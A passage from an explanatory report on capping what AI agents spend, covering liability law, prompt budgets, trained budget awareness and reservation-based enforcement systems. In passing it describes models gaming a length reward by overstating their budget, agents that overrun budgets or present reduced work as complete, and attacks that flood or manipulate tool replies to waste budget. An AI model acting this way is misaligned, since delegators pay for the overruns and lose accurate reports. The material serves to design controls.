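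The seller's knowledge can matter when an automated purchase goes badly wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against a platform that had cancelled cryptocurrency trades made by programs at about 250 times the market price. The platform had treated the trades as an obvious mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the programs had no knowledge of their own. Those programs followed fixed rules, and a developer can predict much less about what a language model will buy.

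The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, deals with such surprises more directly. It attributes a system's action to the party that uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. A seller might therefore be unable to enforce a household agent's order for 10,000 chairs, but an order for a laptop at twice the price the user wanted to pay would probably stand. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

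Consumer protection against unauthorised payments helps mainly when someone steals a card or its details. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. US debit rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. In the European Union, a consumer who hasn't acted fraudulently or with gross negligence is usually liable for at most €50, but a payment is unauthorised only if the payer did not consent to it.

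A user who gives an agent a card and asks it to shop has therefore weakened any later claim that the agent's purchases were unauthorised. The case is harder if an outsider hijacks the agent, because the user authorised the agent but not the outsider. The dispute may depend on proof of what the user allowed. Payment mandates, which are signed records of an agent's permission to pay, are meant to supply that proof. The provider has a stronger position on automatic refills, because the customer accepted them in the billing settings.

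### How far the loss can really go

A delegator's loss is always finite, but by default no limit on it is tied to the value of the task. Other parties set the existing limits for their own reasons.

Providers limit how fast a customer can use their models. At Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Fable 5.2, an agent can send 500,000 uncached input tokens and receive 100,000 output tokens a minute. If it writes all the input to the cache, it would spend $9 a minute and reach the $500 monthly cap in about 56 minutes. At the highest standard limits, it could spend $72 a minute and reach the $200,000 cap in about 46 hours.

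These calculations leave out cached text that the agent reads, which does not count towards the token limits. The highest tier allows 13,000 requests a minute. If each request rereads 100,000 cached tokens, the agent spends another $260 a minute and reaches the cap in about ten hours. Rate limits are therefore least effective against a runaway loop that mostly rereads its own history, as many accidental loops do. They also do not limit purchases from other sellers.

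A card limit can stop automatic refills, because the bank declines the payment and the balance then runs out. It offers less protection when the provider bills after use, because the customer still owes the money if the card fails, and the provider can demand it another way.

Refunds sometimes reduce the loss, but they are hard to predict. The operator of the DN42 agent said AWS reduced the bill by about 71%, while Albergotti got nothing back from OpenAI. Credits bought from OpenAI are non-refundable, and Google refunds unused Gemini credits only to customers who switch to paying after use.

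Insolvency sets the final limit on the delegator's loss. If a limited company cannot pay, its owners usually lose no more than they invested, and the provider and other creditors bear the rest. An individual who runs an agent on a personal account lacks this protection and may lose savings before bankruptcy ends the debt.

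## Telling an agent its budget

A soft limit is a budget that the software includes in the agent's context but does not enforce. The software often adds a running count of what the agent has used, and it relies on the model to economise. This gives the agent cost information it normally lacks and avoids cutting off work halfway through.

### A budget in the prompt

The simplest soft limit is a sentence in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on single replies to maths questions. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens when told to think step by step. When also told to use fewer than 50 tokens, it wrote 86 and still got the right answer, but when told to use fewer than 10, it wrote 157.

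Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity". As the budget shrinks, replies get shorter up to a point and then longer again. The researchers suggest that a model ignores a limit too tight to meet and goes back to reasoning at length. The reply exceeded even the 50-token budget by 72%, but that budget still cut its length by two-thirds.

The TALE method is meant to avoid unrealistic budgets by first asking the model to estimate how many tokens a question needs, then putting that estimate in the prompt. On average across six sets of maths questions, output fell from 461 tokens to 149 and cost fell by 59%, while accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell most on college-level questions, from 78% to 70%.

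### Training a model to keep to its budget

A number at the start of a prompt doesn't tell the model how much of the budget it has used. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, therefore inserted control tokens, special markers that show the remaining share of the budget, at every eighth of the allowed length. They trained small models on examples containing these markers and then used reinforcement learning. Part of the reward depended on the reply's length *y* and the budget *B*:

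max(1 − *γ*((*B* − *y*)/*B*)², 0)

Here *γ* is 1 for a reply within the budget and 16 for a longer one. A reply that uses half its budget receives 0.75, as does one that exceeds its budget by an eighth. A reply that exceeds its budget by a quarter receives 0.

On 500 maths problems, the smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) finished within a 2,000-token budget 79.8% of the time and within a 10,000-token budget 97.2% of the time. The software cut off the remaining replies at the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for a final answer, so the system also relied on a hard cap. At an earlier stage, when the model had been trained only on 6,000-token budgets, it kept to the 2,000-token budget 47% of the time.

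The training also created an incentive to exceed the budget. A correct answer added 0.7 to the reward and a well-judged length added at most 0.15, so a correct answer that ran far over budget scored higher than a wrong answer of the ideal length. Reversing those weights would improve compliance but reward short wrong answers.

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state their own budget before answering. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 61% shorter on average across three maths tests. Its accuracy rose on two tests and fell by about one percentage point on the hardest. In the version that kept to its budgets best, 96% of replies came within 50% of the stated budget, but only 65% within 20%.

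The model also learned to game the reward when the researchers allowed a wide, fixed margin around its stated budget. It began to overstate the budget it needed and finish near the bottom of the permitted range. Li and colleagues then narrowed the margin as training went on. A delegator that lets an agent propose its own budget faces a similar problem, since a generous estimate is easier to stay within.

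### A counter that runs during the task

Agents also spend money on tool calls, which a limit on reply length doesn't cover. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate allowances for web searches and page visits. After each tool result, their Budget Tracker adds a short note giving the number of calls used and remaining. The software ended a run when either allowance ran out, so the study measured how well agents used a budget, not whether they would have obeyed it without enforcement.

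The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require persistent web research.

| Agent | Allowance per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No counter | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No counter | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With counter | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

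A larger allowance alone helped little, because the agent without a counter usually stopped after about 14 searches even when it could make 100. With a counter and an allowance of 10, the agent did as well as the one without a counter did with 100, at 31% lower cost. But the saving came from the smaller allowance. Adding the counter at an allowance of 10 raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, because the agent used more of its allowance.

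The researchers' larger system, BATS, also adjusts its plans to the remaining budget and checks proposed answers. With 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, nearly twice as many as the plain agent. It keeps starting new attempts until it runs out of calls to a tool. When it could stop at the first answer that passed its own check, accuracy was 18.7%, so about half of the improvement depended on continuing past that answer. A delegator who wants to save money should therefore tell the agent that it doesn't have to use the whole budget.

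### A provider's countdown

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, in beta as of mid-2026, that lets a developer set a token budget for a whole run. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown visible only to the model, so it can pace itself and finish with a summary before the budget runs out. According to the documentation, the budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if stopping midway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

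The countdown includes each piece of model output and each tool result only once, but the provider charges for the resent history at every step, so the countdown doesn't measure the bill. In the hundred-step run from the first section, the countdown would fall by about 200,000 tokens, but the delegator would pay for 10.4 million input tokens. The countdown would fall by the same amount whether the run cost about $6 with caching or $85 without it.

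A developer can also make the countdown wrong. After the agent's software compacts the history, the server has no record of how much the agent used before, so the software must supply the remaining amount or the countdown restarts from the full budget. If the software supplies a reduced amount but still resends the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the agent stops early. Changing the amount at each request also invalidates the cache.

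Anthropic advises customers to measure their usual consumption without a budget, then start with a budget that covers 99% of tasks. This is a sensible way to avoid disrupting ordinary work, but it requires a history of similar tasks, which new kinds of tasks lack.

### How often agents exceed a stated budget

Telling an agent its budget doesn't ensure that it complies. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) added prices to a benchmark of tool use. Giving agents feedback on their costs helped them complete more tasks, but GPT-4.1 mini still broke its budget in 32.8% of tasks. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Many runs exhausted a stated budget of 5 million tokens, and the software stopped them. Some agents produced much better results with the stop switched off, so they had evidently planned badly for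 their budget. The study attributes many other weak results to poor decisions unrelated to the budget.

Agents don't necessarily use all of an ample budget. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models budgets of $1 to $50 for each accounting task, stated in the prompt as a number of tokens. At $50, the models used 64.7% of the budget on average, and the cap constrained at most 16.9% of any model's runs. Within a given budget, tasks that used more tokens didn't get higher scores. This shows that the largest budget was more than most tasks needed, but not that the models were trying to save tokens. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents economise by varying the budget on the same task and checking whether the agent's choice of tools changes.

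Training can help agents keep to a budget, as it can help models that write single replies. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that agents often overspent when overspending had no consequences in training. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the budget adapted to budgets they had not seen and to a separate simulated environment. One reward produced the best compliance and another most often led to success within the budget, so a developer has to choose between them.

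### Can an agent forecast its own cost?

An agent can plan for a budget only if it has some idea of what the task will cost. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to inspect each of 500 software problems and predict their token use before attempting a solution. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens, for which predictions stayed low even when actual use reached millions. For two older Claude models, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

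Some of this error is unavoidable, because the same agent can take different paths on the same problem. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a sensible forecast would be a range. *TokenCast* tested ranges that were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time. The models' own ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time at the start of a task, and 77% once the run was under way.

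The paper's own forecasting program, which learns from records of past runs and makes no model calls, reached 82% at the start and 91% during the run. But its starting ranges were about twice as wide, which accounts for much of its early advantage. Its forecasts became clearly more accurate than the alternatives only after it had data from part of the run. An early budget is therefore a guess that the delegator should expect to revise.

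A more capable model isn't necessarily much better at judging its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate their remaining needs at every step and to raise an alert when success was unlikely. Budget awareness correlated with general strength at only about 0.35, though training improved budget awareness. An agent that cannot recognise a hopeless task will keep using tokens on it. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, with Kimi K2 using about two million more.

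### Time budgets

Models can overestimate the time a task needs even when they underestimate the tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' estimates before a task were four to seven times the actual duration, and that they often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. An agent with a deadline and a token budget could therefore rush because it overestimates the time it needs, and still exceed its token budget because it underestimates the tokens.

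Giving the agent a clock doesn't fully solve this. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents continue to fail when they receive timestamps. They also need to know how long their next action will take, which may depend on software outside their control. *Timely Machine* (2026) expresses the total time as the sum, over all steps, of the time the model spends writing and the time its tools take:

*t* = Σ(*t*_gen + *t*_tool)

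Writing fewer tokens shortens a run proportionally when an agent uses no tools, but may barely shorten it when the agent does. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with six seconds of writing and a five-minute test suite. The run lasts 51 minutes, and halving the writing saves 30 seconds. To meet a 30-minute deadline, the agent would have to run the tests less often, and might miss a fault.

### Stopping too early

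A budget can also make an agent do too little. Anthropic warns that if a budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, greatly reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Its example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the lowest the feature accepts, for several hours of coding. The delegator may not notice a reduced scope if the agent presents the result as complete.

Models sometimes give up even when they have enough room. *Lost in Context* (2026) calls this "context anxiety". Models that showed it overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while models that attempted the problem without showing it underestimated by 19%. Underestimating leads to overruns, but it also leads models to attempt problems they can solve.

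*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that agents allowed to choose when to compact their history had a related habit of doing so early. Without instructions about timing, Claude Opus first compacted after using a median of 16% of a 128,000-token context budget. Compacting early can remove information the agent needs later. When told to consider it only at 85%, Claude Opus almost never compacted. The paper suggests that training may cause early compaction in some models, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs.

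Shorter reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Li and colleagues found 20 school maths problems that the original model solved but SelfBudgeter got wrong with a much shorter answer. One asked for the number of fish in each of two aquariums, and the shorter answer gave the total for both. SelfBudgeter solved 173 problems that the original model got wrong, so the shorter answers were better overall on this test. But a delegator who sees only one answer can't tell whether the shorter reasoning left out repetition or a necessary step.

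### Why a soft limit guarantees nothing

Lower average costs don't limit the worst case. Suppose a budget notice reduces the average cost of a task from $1 to 60 cents, saving $400 over 1,000 tasks. One agent that ignores the notice and spends as fast as the accounting agent in Mandiant's case would use up those savings in about 30 seconds.

An agent may ignore its budget because other text in its context gives it a reason to continue. The manipulated tools described earlier did this by requesting corrections and reporting unfinished work. An agent that treats these messages as part of its task may prioritize finishing over staying within budget. A countdown from the provider is harder to lose or imitate than a sentence in the prompt, but the model can still ignore it.

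Whoever runs the agent may also have no incentive to keep it within budget. A delegatee that earns a margin on every token controls the prompt, so it can leave out the delegator's limit or tell the agent to be thorough. Some overruns don't depend on the model's decisions. In some of the retry loops that Hou and colleagues found, faulty code keeps sending the same request and discarding the reply, so the model can't stop the loop.

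Developers can combine a soft limit with an enforced one, as the framework Agent Contracts does, so that the agent has a chance to finish in an orderly way before the software stops it. Anthropic recommends using its countdown with a hard limit on the length of each reply, although this does not limit the number of replies. For agents that Anthropic hosts, *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced limit on spending across a whole session.

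## Enforcing a cap from outside the agent

Providers' hard caps block further spending regardless of what the model does, but they cover a whole project or company and can take effect minutes late. A delegator can also run its own software to cap spending on a single task. That software can add up costs after each call or set credit aside before it, and the choice determines how far an agent can exceed the cap.

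### A contract for each task

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose attaching a contract to each task to limit what the agent may consume while doing it. The earlier Contract Net Protocol of 1980 used contracts to decide which software agent should do a job. Ye and Tan's contract has seven parts, shown here with examples for an agent that reviews code.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
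|---|---|---|
| *I* | Accepted input | A repository and the number of a proposed change |
| *O* | Required output and minimum quality | A summary, a list of problems and a verdict |
| *S* | Permitted skills and tools | Running tests, but not making payments |
| *R* | Budget for each resource | 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision |
| *T* | Start time and duration | Ten minutes from activation |
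| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | All problems listed, verdict given |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract regardless of success | A budget used up, time over, cancellation |

A contract starts as a draft. Activating it sets the resources aside and starts the monitoring. An active contract then ends in one of four states:

- fulfilled, if the weights of the criteria that the agent has met add up to a chosen threshold
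- violated, if consumption of any resource reaches its budget
- expired, if the time runs out
- terminated, if someone cancels it

The software releases unused resources when the work reaches its single final state, and an auditor can use that state to see why the work stopped. A human contractor who breaks an agreement can lose future work. Most language-model agents exist for only one task, so Ye and Tan halt the agent instead of punishing it.

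A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action. It can summarise the position in one number, the share used of whichever limit is closest:

utilization = max(elapsed time / allowed time, largest *c*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the amount of resource *i* used so far and *b*ᵢ is its budget. An agent that has used 40,000 of its 50,000 tokens and one of its three rounds has a utilization of 0.8 if less than 80% of its time has passed. The prompt also shows the agent its remaining budget, so the contract combines a soft limit with a hard one.

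### One call can break the budget

Ye and Tan acknowledge that this design can let spending exceed the cap. The provider reports a call's token use only when the call ends, even if the text arrives word by word, so the monitor cannot stop a call in progress and can only refuse the next one. If the cap is *C* and the most expensive call costs *m*, spending can reach almost *C* + *m*.

Suppose an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 has spent 49 cents of a 50-cent budget and then sends 400,000 uncached tokens, which cost $3.20. The monitor halts it at $3.69, more than seven times the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, the monitor stopped an agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000. They present this as evidence that enforcement works, but the agent still exceeded its budget by 40%.

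The cost limit that Zhang and colleagues tested against padded tool replies has the same gap, since it stops only the calls after the one that exceeds it. When they replayed attacks designed around the limits, spending reached 10.5 cents under a 10-cent limit. The excess was small because no single call cost much.

### What the contracts changed

Ye and Tan's main test used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without.

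| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Limit on rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 90% saving must come from halving the permitted rounds, limiting runs to six model calls, and showing the remaining budget in the prompts. It did not come from the cap of 50,000 tokens, because no run under contract reached it. Given the average of 3,461 tokens and the reported variance of 10.1 million, none of those runs can have used more than about 30,000. A fair test of the cap would give both groups the same limit on rounds.

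The contract may also have reduced the agents' success rate. They solved 37 problems with it and 42 without it. If the contract made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). This doesn't show that the success rates are equal, since a rough 95% interval for the contract's effect runs from a gain of two percentage points to a loss of 16. The contract still looks worthwhile on these problems, because tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to 6,500.

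In a smaller test of 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23%. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

A third experiment shows how a time limit can cause failures. Agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles under a contract that allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% under one that allowed 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. Under the 30-second contract 26% of the runs timed out, compared with 10% under the 90-second one. If timed-out runs counted as failures, the agents solved about 95% of the puzzles they finished under either contract, so the deadline explains most of the difference, which Ye and Tan interpret as a trade-off between quality and resources.

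### Reserving before spending

Enforcement software can prevent a single call from taking spending past the cap by reserving the most that call could cost before sending it. Khan tested this on a retry loop with a cap of two cents. Five common set-ups exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved the money first never did. Three of the five set-ups limit steps or turns instead of money, and the other two add up costs after each call.

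Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Khan also ran the reserving program 160 times at various levels of randomness, again without an overshoot. The program uses Khan's budget type for Rust, but a four-line Python counter that reserved first did just as well with a single agent.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, build a full system around reservation. A trusted program called the host manages the task. It includes a gateway, the component through which every model and tool call must pass. A model call goes through five steps:

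1. Quote. The gateway counts the tokens in the exact request, adds a small margin for counting errors, and adds the longest reply it will allow. The total is the quote, *q*.
2. Reserve. The gateway moves *q* tokens of credit from the task's budget to a separate account for calls under way. If the budget holds less than *q*, the gateway doesn't send the call.
3. Dispatch. The gateway records that it is sending the request, then sends it.
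4. Settle. The provider reports the actual consumption, *c*. The gateway records *c* as spent and returns *q* − *c* to the budget, whether or not the call was useful.
5. Release. The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent.

Checking the budget and reserving credit have to happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise, simultaneous calls can cause the same race condition as sub-agents that share a budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a software layer for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preflight check, which rejects a call that would exceed the remaining budget but sets no credit aside.

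### Why spending cannot exceed the cap

The host keeps one ledger for the whole task. At every moment it satisfies

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*_node + *A*_ordinary + *A*_recovery

*H* is the total cap, *S* is settled spending, and *P* is the credit held for calls under way. The other three terms are unspent credit. *A*_node has been allocated to subtasks, *A*_ordinary has not yet been allocated, and *A*_recovery is reserved for interrupted work.

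In one example, the cap is 500,000 tokens, with 50,000 in the reserve and 120,000 allocated to the first subtask. The agent's first request contains 23,600 tokens. Adding a margin of 400 and the maximum reply of 16,000 gives a quote of 40,000. The model writes 1,400 tokens, so the call consumes 25,000.

| Moment | Settled | Under way | Subtask | Unallocated | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
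| Before the call | 0 | 0 | 120,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| After reserving | 0 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| After settling | 25,000 | 0 | 95,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Each step only moves credit between columns, so the total stays at *H*. No column can become negative, because the gateway never reserves more than the subtask holds and a call never consumes more than its quote. Settled spending equals *H* minus the other four columns, so it cannot exceed *H*.

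Suppose a tool returns 512 KiB of filler, which is about 131,000 tokens. The next request would contain about 156,000 tokens, and its quote would be about 172,000. The subtask has 95,000 tokens left, so the gateway blocks the call before anyone pays for it. A monitor that checks usage between calls would allow it, because the subtask has used 25,000 of its 120,000 tokens.

Reservation can also block work that would have fit under the cap. Khan's default estimate, based on the length of the text, set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average (the median was 2.5 times). In one trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18. Almost a cent remained, enough for five more tasks at the average cost of about 0.18 cents, but the typical reservation was just over a cent. Having the provider count a request's tokens first makes the reservation nearly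 exact but adds one to two seconds to each call.

### Calls that never report back

If the gateway gets no reply to a request, treats the call as failed and returns the reserved credit, the agent can spend that credit twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with an allowance of two paid calls, one each for workers A and B. B makes its call. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The controlling software stops waiting for A and refunds its unit, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on an allowance of two.

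Zhu and Wang never release a reservation just because time has passed. The credit stays charged until the gateway receives an authenticated record of the outcome or proof that nothing happened. If neither arrives, the software can write the credit off but cannot reuse it. *Bounded Autonomy* likewise keeps unresolved calls in *P* and doesn't blindly resend them. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when it has no better measurement.

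These rules protect the cap by overstating what the agent has spent. An agent may therefore run out of credit after several lost replies, even if the calls cost nothing. Zhu and Wang say their guarantee covers the spending limit but not the resolution of every uncertain operation.

### Sizing a budget from ordinary runs

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the host divides a task into a fixed graph of subtasks, each with its own permitted tools and completion test. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add subtasks. The host grants each subtask its budget once, after the subtasks it depends on have passed their tests. The tests check records such as a customer's order, so an agent cannot get more budget by reporting that it has finished.

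The budget comes from ordinary runs without an attack. A subtask needs more starting credit than it spends, because there must be room for the full quote before each call. If its calls cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, with quotes *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the credit it needs is the largest value, over all calls *j*, of

*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ

Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 tokens, and each call's quote is 15,000 tokens more than the call uses. The subtask uses 75,000 tokens in total but needs 90,000 at the start, because it has already used 45,000 before the third call and needs another 45,000 to cover that call's quote.

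The system finds how much the most demanding subtask in each training task needed and takes the 95th percentile of these amounts as a baseline. To estimate how far the baseline falls short on new tasks, it divides the training tasks into five groups and tests each group against a baseline calculated from the other four. It then adds a correction from the upper end of these errors. The subtask receives the larger of the corrected baseline and the quote for its first call, plus 2%.

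Every subtask in the same field gets the same baseline credit, so a simple lookup gets as much as the hardest job. This reduces false interruptions, but an attacker who reaches the lookup can waste nearly all of its credit.

The method also needs many successful runs. The correction is the error ranked ⌈0.95(*n* + 1)⌉ from the bottom among *n* training tasks (the brackets mean rounding up). With three tasks, the required rank is four, so there is no such error and the paper's own rule makes calibration unavailable. Yet the paper reports results for a field with three training tasks. An incomplete training task counts as an infinite error, so the correction for the banking field, which has 58 training tasks, is finite only if at most one is incomplete. The agents completed about half of the banking tasks in the final test. The researchers may have repeated failed training tasks until they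 succeeded, but the paper doesn't describe this. It says that the correction carries no general statistical guarantee.

### A recovery pool that never refills

An agent that runs out of budget may have nearly finished its task. If the host gave it a new budget after each interruption, an attacker could keep causing interruptions and the total budget would have no limit. If the host ended the task, the delegator would lose the work already done.

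*Bounded Autonomy* sets aside 10% of the total cap at the start for recovery. All subtasks share this pool, and the system allows at most three recovery attempts in a run. Recovery calls go through the same reservation and settlement steps as other calls. Only unused reservations return to the pool, so a successful recovery doesn't restore the credit it used. Restarting or renaming the agent doesn't allow more attempts, because the ledger records them across the whole run.

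The host can start a recovery after a subtask exhausts its budget, after a temporary fault, or when it detects a loop, such as identical calls or repeated errors without progress. It first checks which actions took effect, so that the agent doesn't repeat a payment. It then builds a new context from verified facts and leaves out suspect text, because any filler from an attacker would keep adding to the agent's running costs.

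### Tests on simulated customer service

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated requests, mostly for an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank. The comparison agent had the same graph of subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery.

On ordinary tasks, the system barely changed average token use. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the agents with and without the system both completed 76% of the tasks, and the system raised token use by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. The change varied by type of task. With Qwen, token use rose by 9.1% on phone-company tasks and fell by 20% on banking tasks. These figures don't include the human work of writing the graphs and completion tests.

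The researchers then simulated three attacks. The first added up to 512 KiB of repetitive text to a tool's reply. The second inserted up to four messages of 128 KiB with instructions to keep full records, so that the text persisted in the agent's context. The third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest intensity.

| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Change in tokens | Success without and with it |
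|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower with it |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Provoked errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The large saving on oversized output is unsurprising, since the gateway prices each request before sending it. But reservations may not account for the whole saving, because the system also limits the size of tool results and replaces the conversation with a short summary between subtasks. The researchers didn't test these parts separately.

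Under persistent context, the system used fewer tokens, but about 18 more of the 127 tasks failed. Dividing average token use by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the system and 495,000 with it. The delegator would have a smaller bill but pay slightly more per completed task.

The provoked errors added little consumption for the system to prevent. Each error message was only 256 bytes long, and the attack raised the unprotected agent's consumption by about 22%. The test was also mild, with only four errors, and a cap would save far more in accidental loops that run for hours. DeepSeek's results showed a similar pattern, with savings of about 74%, 14% and 8%, but its success rate under the strongest persistent-context and error attacks was lower with the system than without it.

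Recovery made a large difference to the protected agent. These figures combine all attack intensities for Qwen.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Subtasks recovered | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 21% | 58% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool output | 23% | 64% | 81% | 19% |
| Provoked errors | 31% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

Since the pool is a tenth of the cap, recovery used only about 2% to 4% of the cap. Chen and colleagues conclude that recovery does more than provide extra attempts. That is plausible, because recovery also removes the attacker's text, but they did not test extra attempts with that text still in the context.

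### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that spending stays within *H* covers only calls that pass through the gateway. The platform must therefore hold the credentials and give the agent no other way to reach a paid service. An agent that finds a second API key in a file can spend money that the ledger does not record.

The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy* also counts only model tokens. The system limits the number and duration of tool calls (400 per run and 120 seconds each in the tests) but doesn't count their cost, so rented servers, as in the DN42 case, would not count towards the cap. Zhu and Wang's ledger avoids this by keeping separate budgets for money, paid calls and other resources.

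Even for model calls, a token cap limits spending only loosely. At Fable 5.2's rates, 500,000 tokens cost ten cents if they are all cache reads and $20 if they are all output. A delegator who wants a dollar limit has to price each part of the request at the highest rate that could apply.

The provider must also report consumption honestly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider charged more than it reported. When it reported half of the true amount, two-thirds of the sessions exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. These overruns occurred because the software returned credit that the agent had already spent. Checking the ledger against the true bill every three calls reduced the average excess from 138% to 23%, but real billing data can arrive hours later. The software could instead keep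 the full reservation after every call. The cap would then hold without honest reports, as long as the quotes were high enough, but most of the budget might go unused.

Hidden reasoning can make the quotes too low. Khan warns that reasoning models may bill for 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible reply contains, and that a limit on the reply doesn't always cover the hidden tokens. Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning first. If a bill exceeds its quote, *Bounded Autonomy* ends the run, but the delegator has already incurred the charge.

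Finally, the host must be able to verify progress, for example by checking a shop's database to confirm a refund. No database can confirm that a research report is thorough, so this design suits routine business processes better than open-ended work.

### Using the cap to stop the task

An attacker who cannot run up an unlimited bill can still make the agent spend its budget on useless work, so that it reaches the cap before finishing its task. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a choice between two harms, because without a budget the attack would keep raising the cost instead of interrupting the task. In *Bounded Autonomy*, agents without recovery completed 21% to 31% of tasks under attack, compared with 76% for the full system under ordinary conditions.

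Reservation can make this attack easier. In the example above, one oversized reply put the next call over budget when the subtask had used only 25,000 tokens. The gateway prevented overspending, but the attacker stopped the subtask without exhausting its budget. A service that never confirms payments can do something similar under Zhu and Wang's rule, since each unanswered request keeps part of the allowance reserved.

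An attacker can also target the limit of three recovery attempts. Under the persistent-context attack on Qwen, the protected agent did about as well as the unprotected one with one to three injected messages, and did worse only with four. The fourth message may have caused an interruption after the agent had used all its recovery attempts. The researchers did not test this explanation, and four provoked errors caused no such drop with Qwen.

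A delegator can make interruptions less likely by shortening tool results before they enter the context, though this may remove something the agent needs. It can also raise the cap when the agent reaches a verified milestone. This helped Zhang and colleagues' agents finish more tasks and increased the average cost from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. A claim of progress from the model or a tool was not enough to raise the cap, so an attacker had to let the agent do real work first.

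A higher fixed cap also makes the task harder to stop, and the right level depends on what failure would cost. If a missed deadline would cost the delegator $1,000, a $5 cap that ends the task early saves very little compared with that loss.

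## Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A cap on one agent may not cover the sub-agents it starts. In the earlier example with 156 agents, a separate $10 cap on each would allow them to spend $1,560 in total. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by fixing the subtasks in advance and recording them all in one ledger. Agents that create their own sub-agents, or that run on several computers, need a rule for dividing the budget and software that applies it correctly when sub-agents act at the same time or messages are lost.

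### The conservation rule

Ye and Tan let an agent issue subcontracts out of its own contract. For each resource, the children's budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and any reserve must fit within the parent's budget *B*:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + reserve ≤ *B*

Under a rule called a conservation law, an agent can divide its budget among sub-agents but cannot increase the total. A sub-agent that delegates further applies the same rule to its own, smaller budget.

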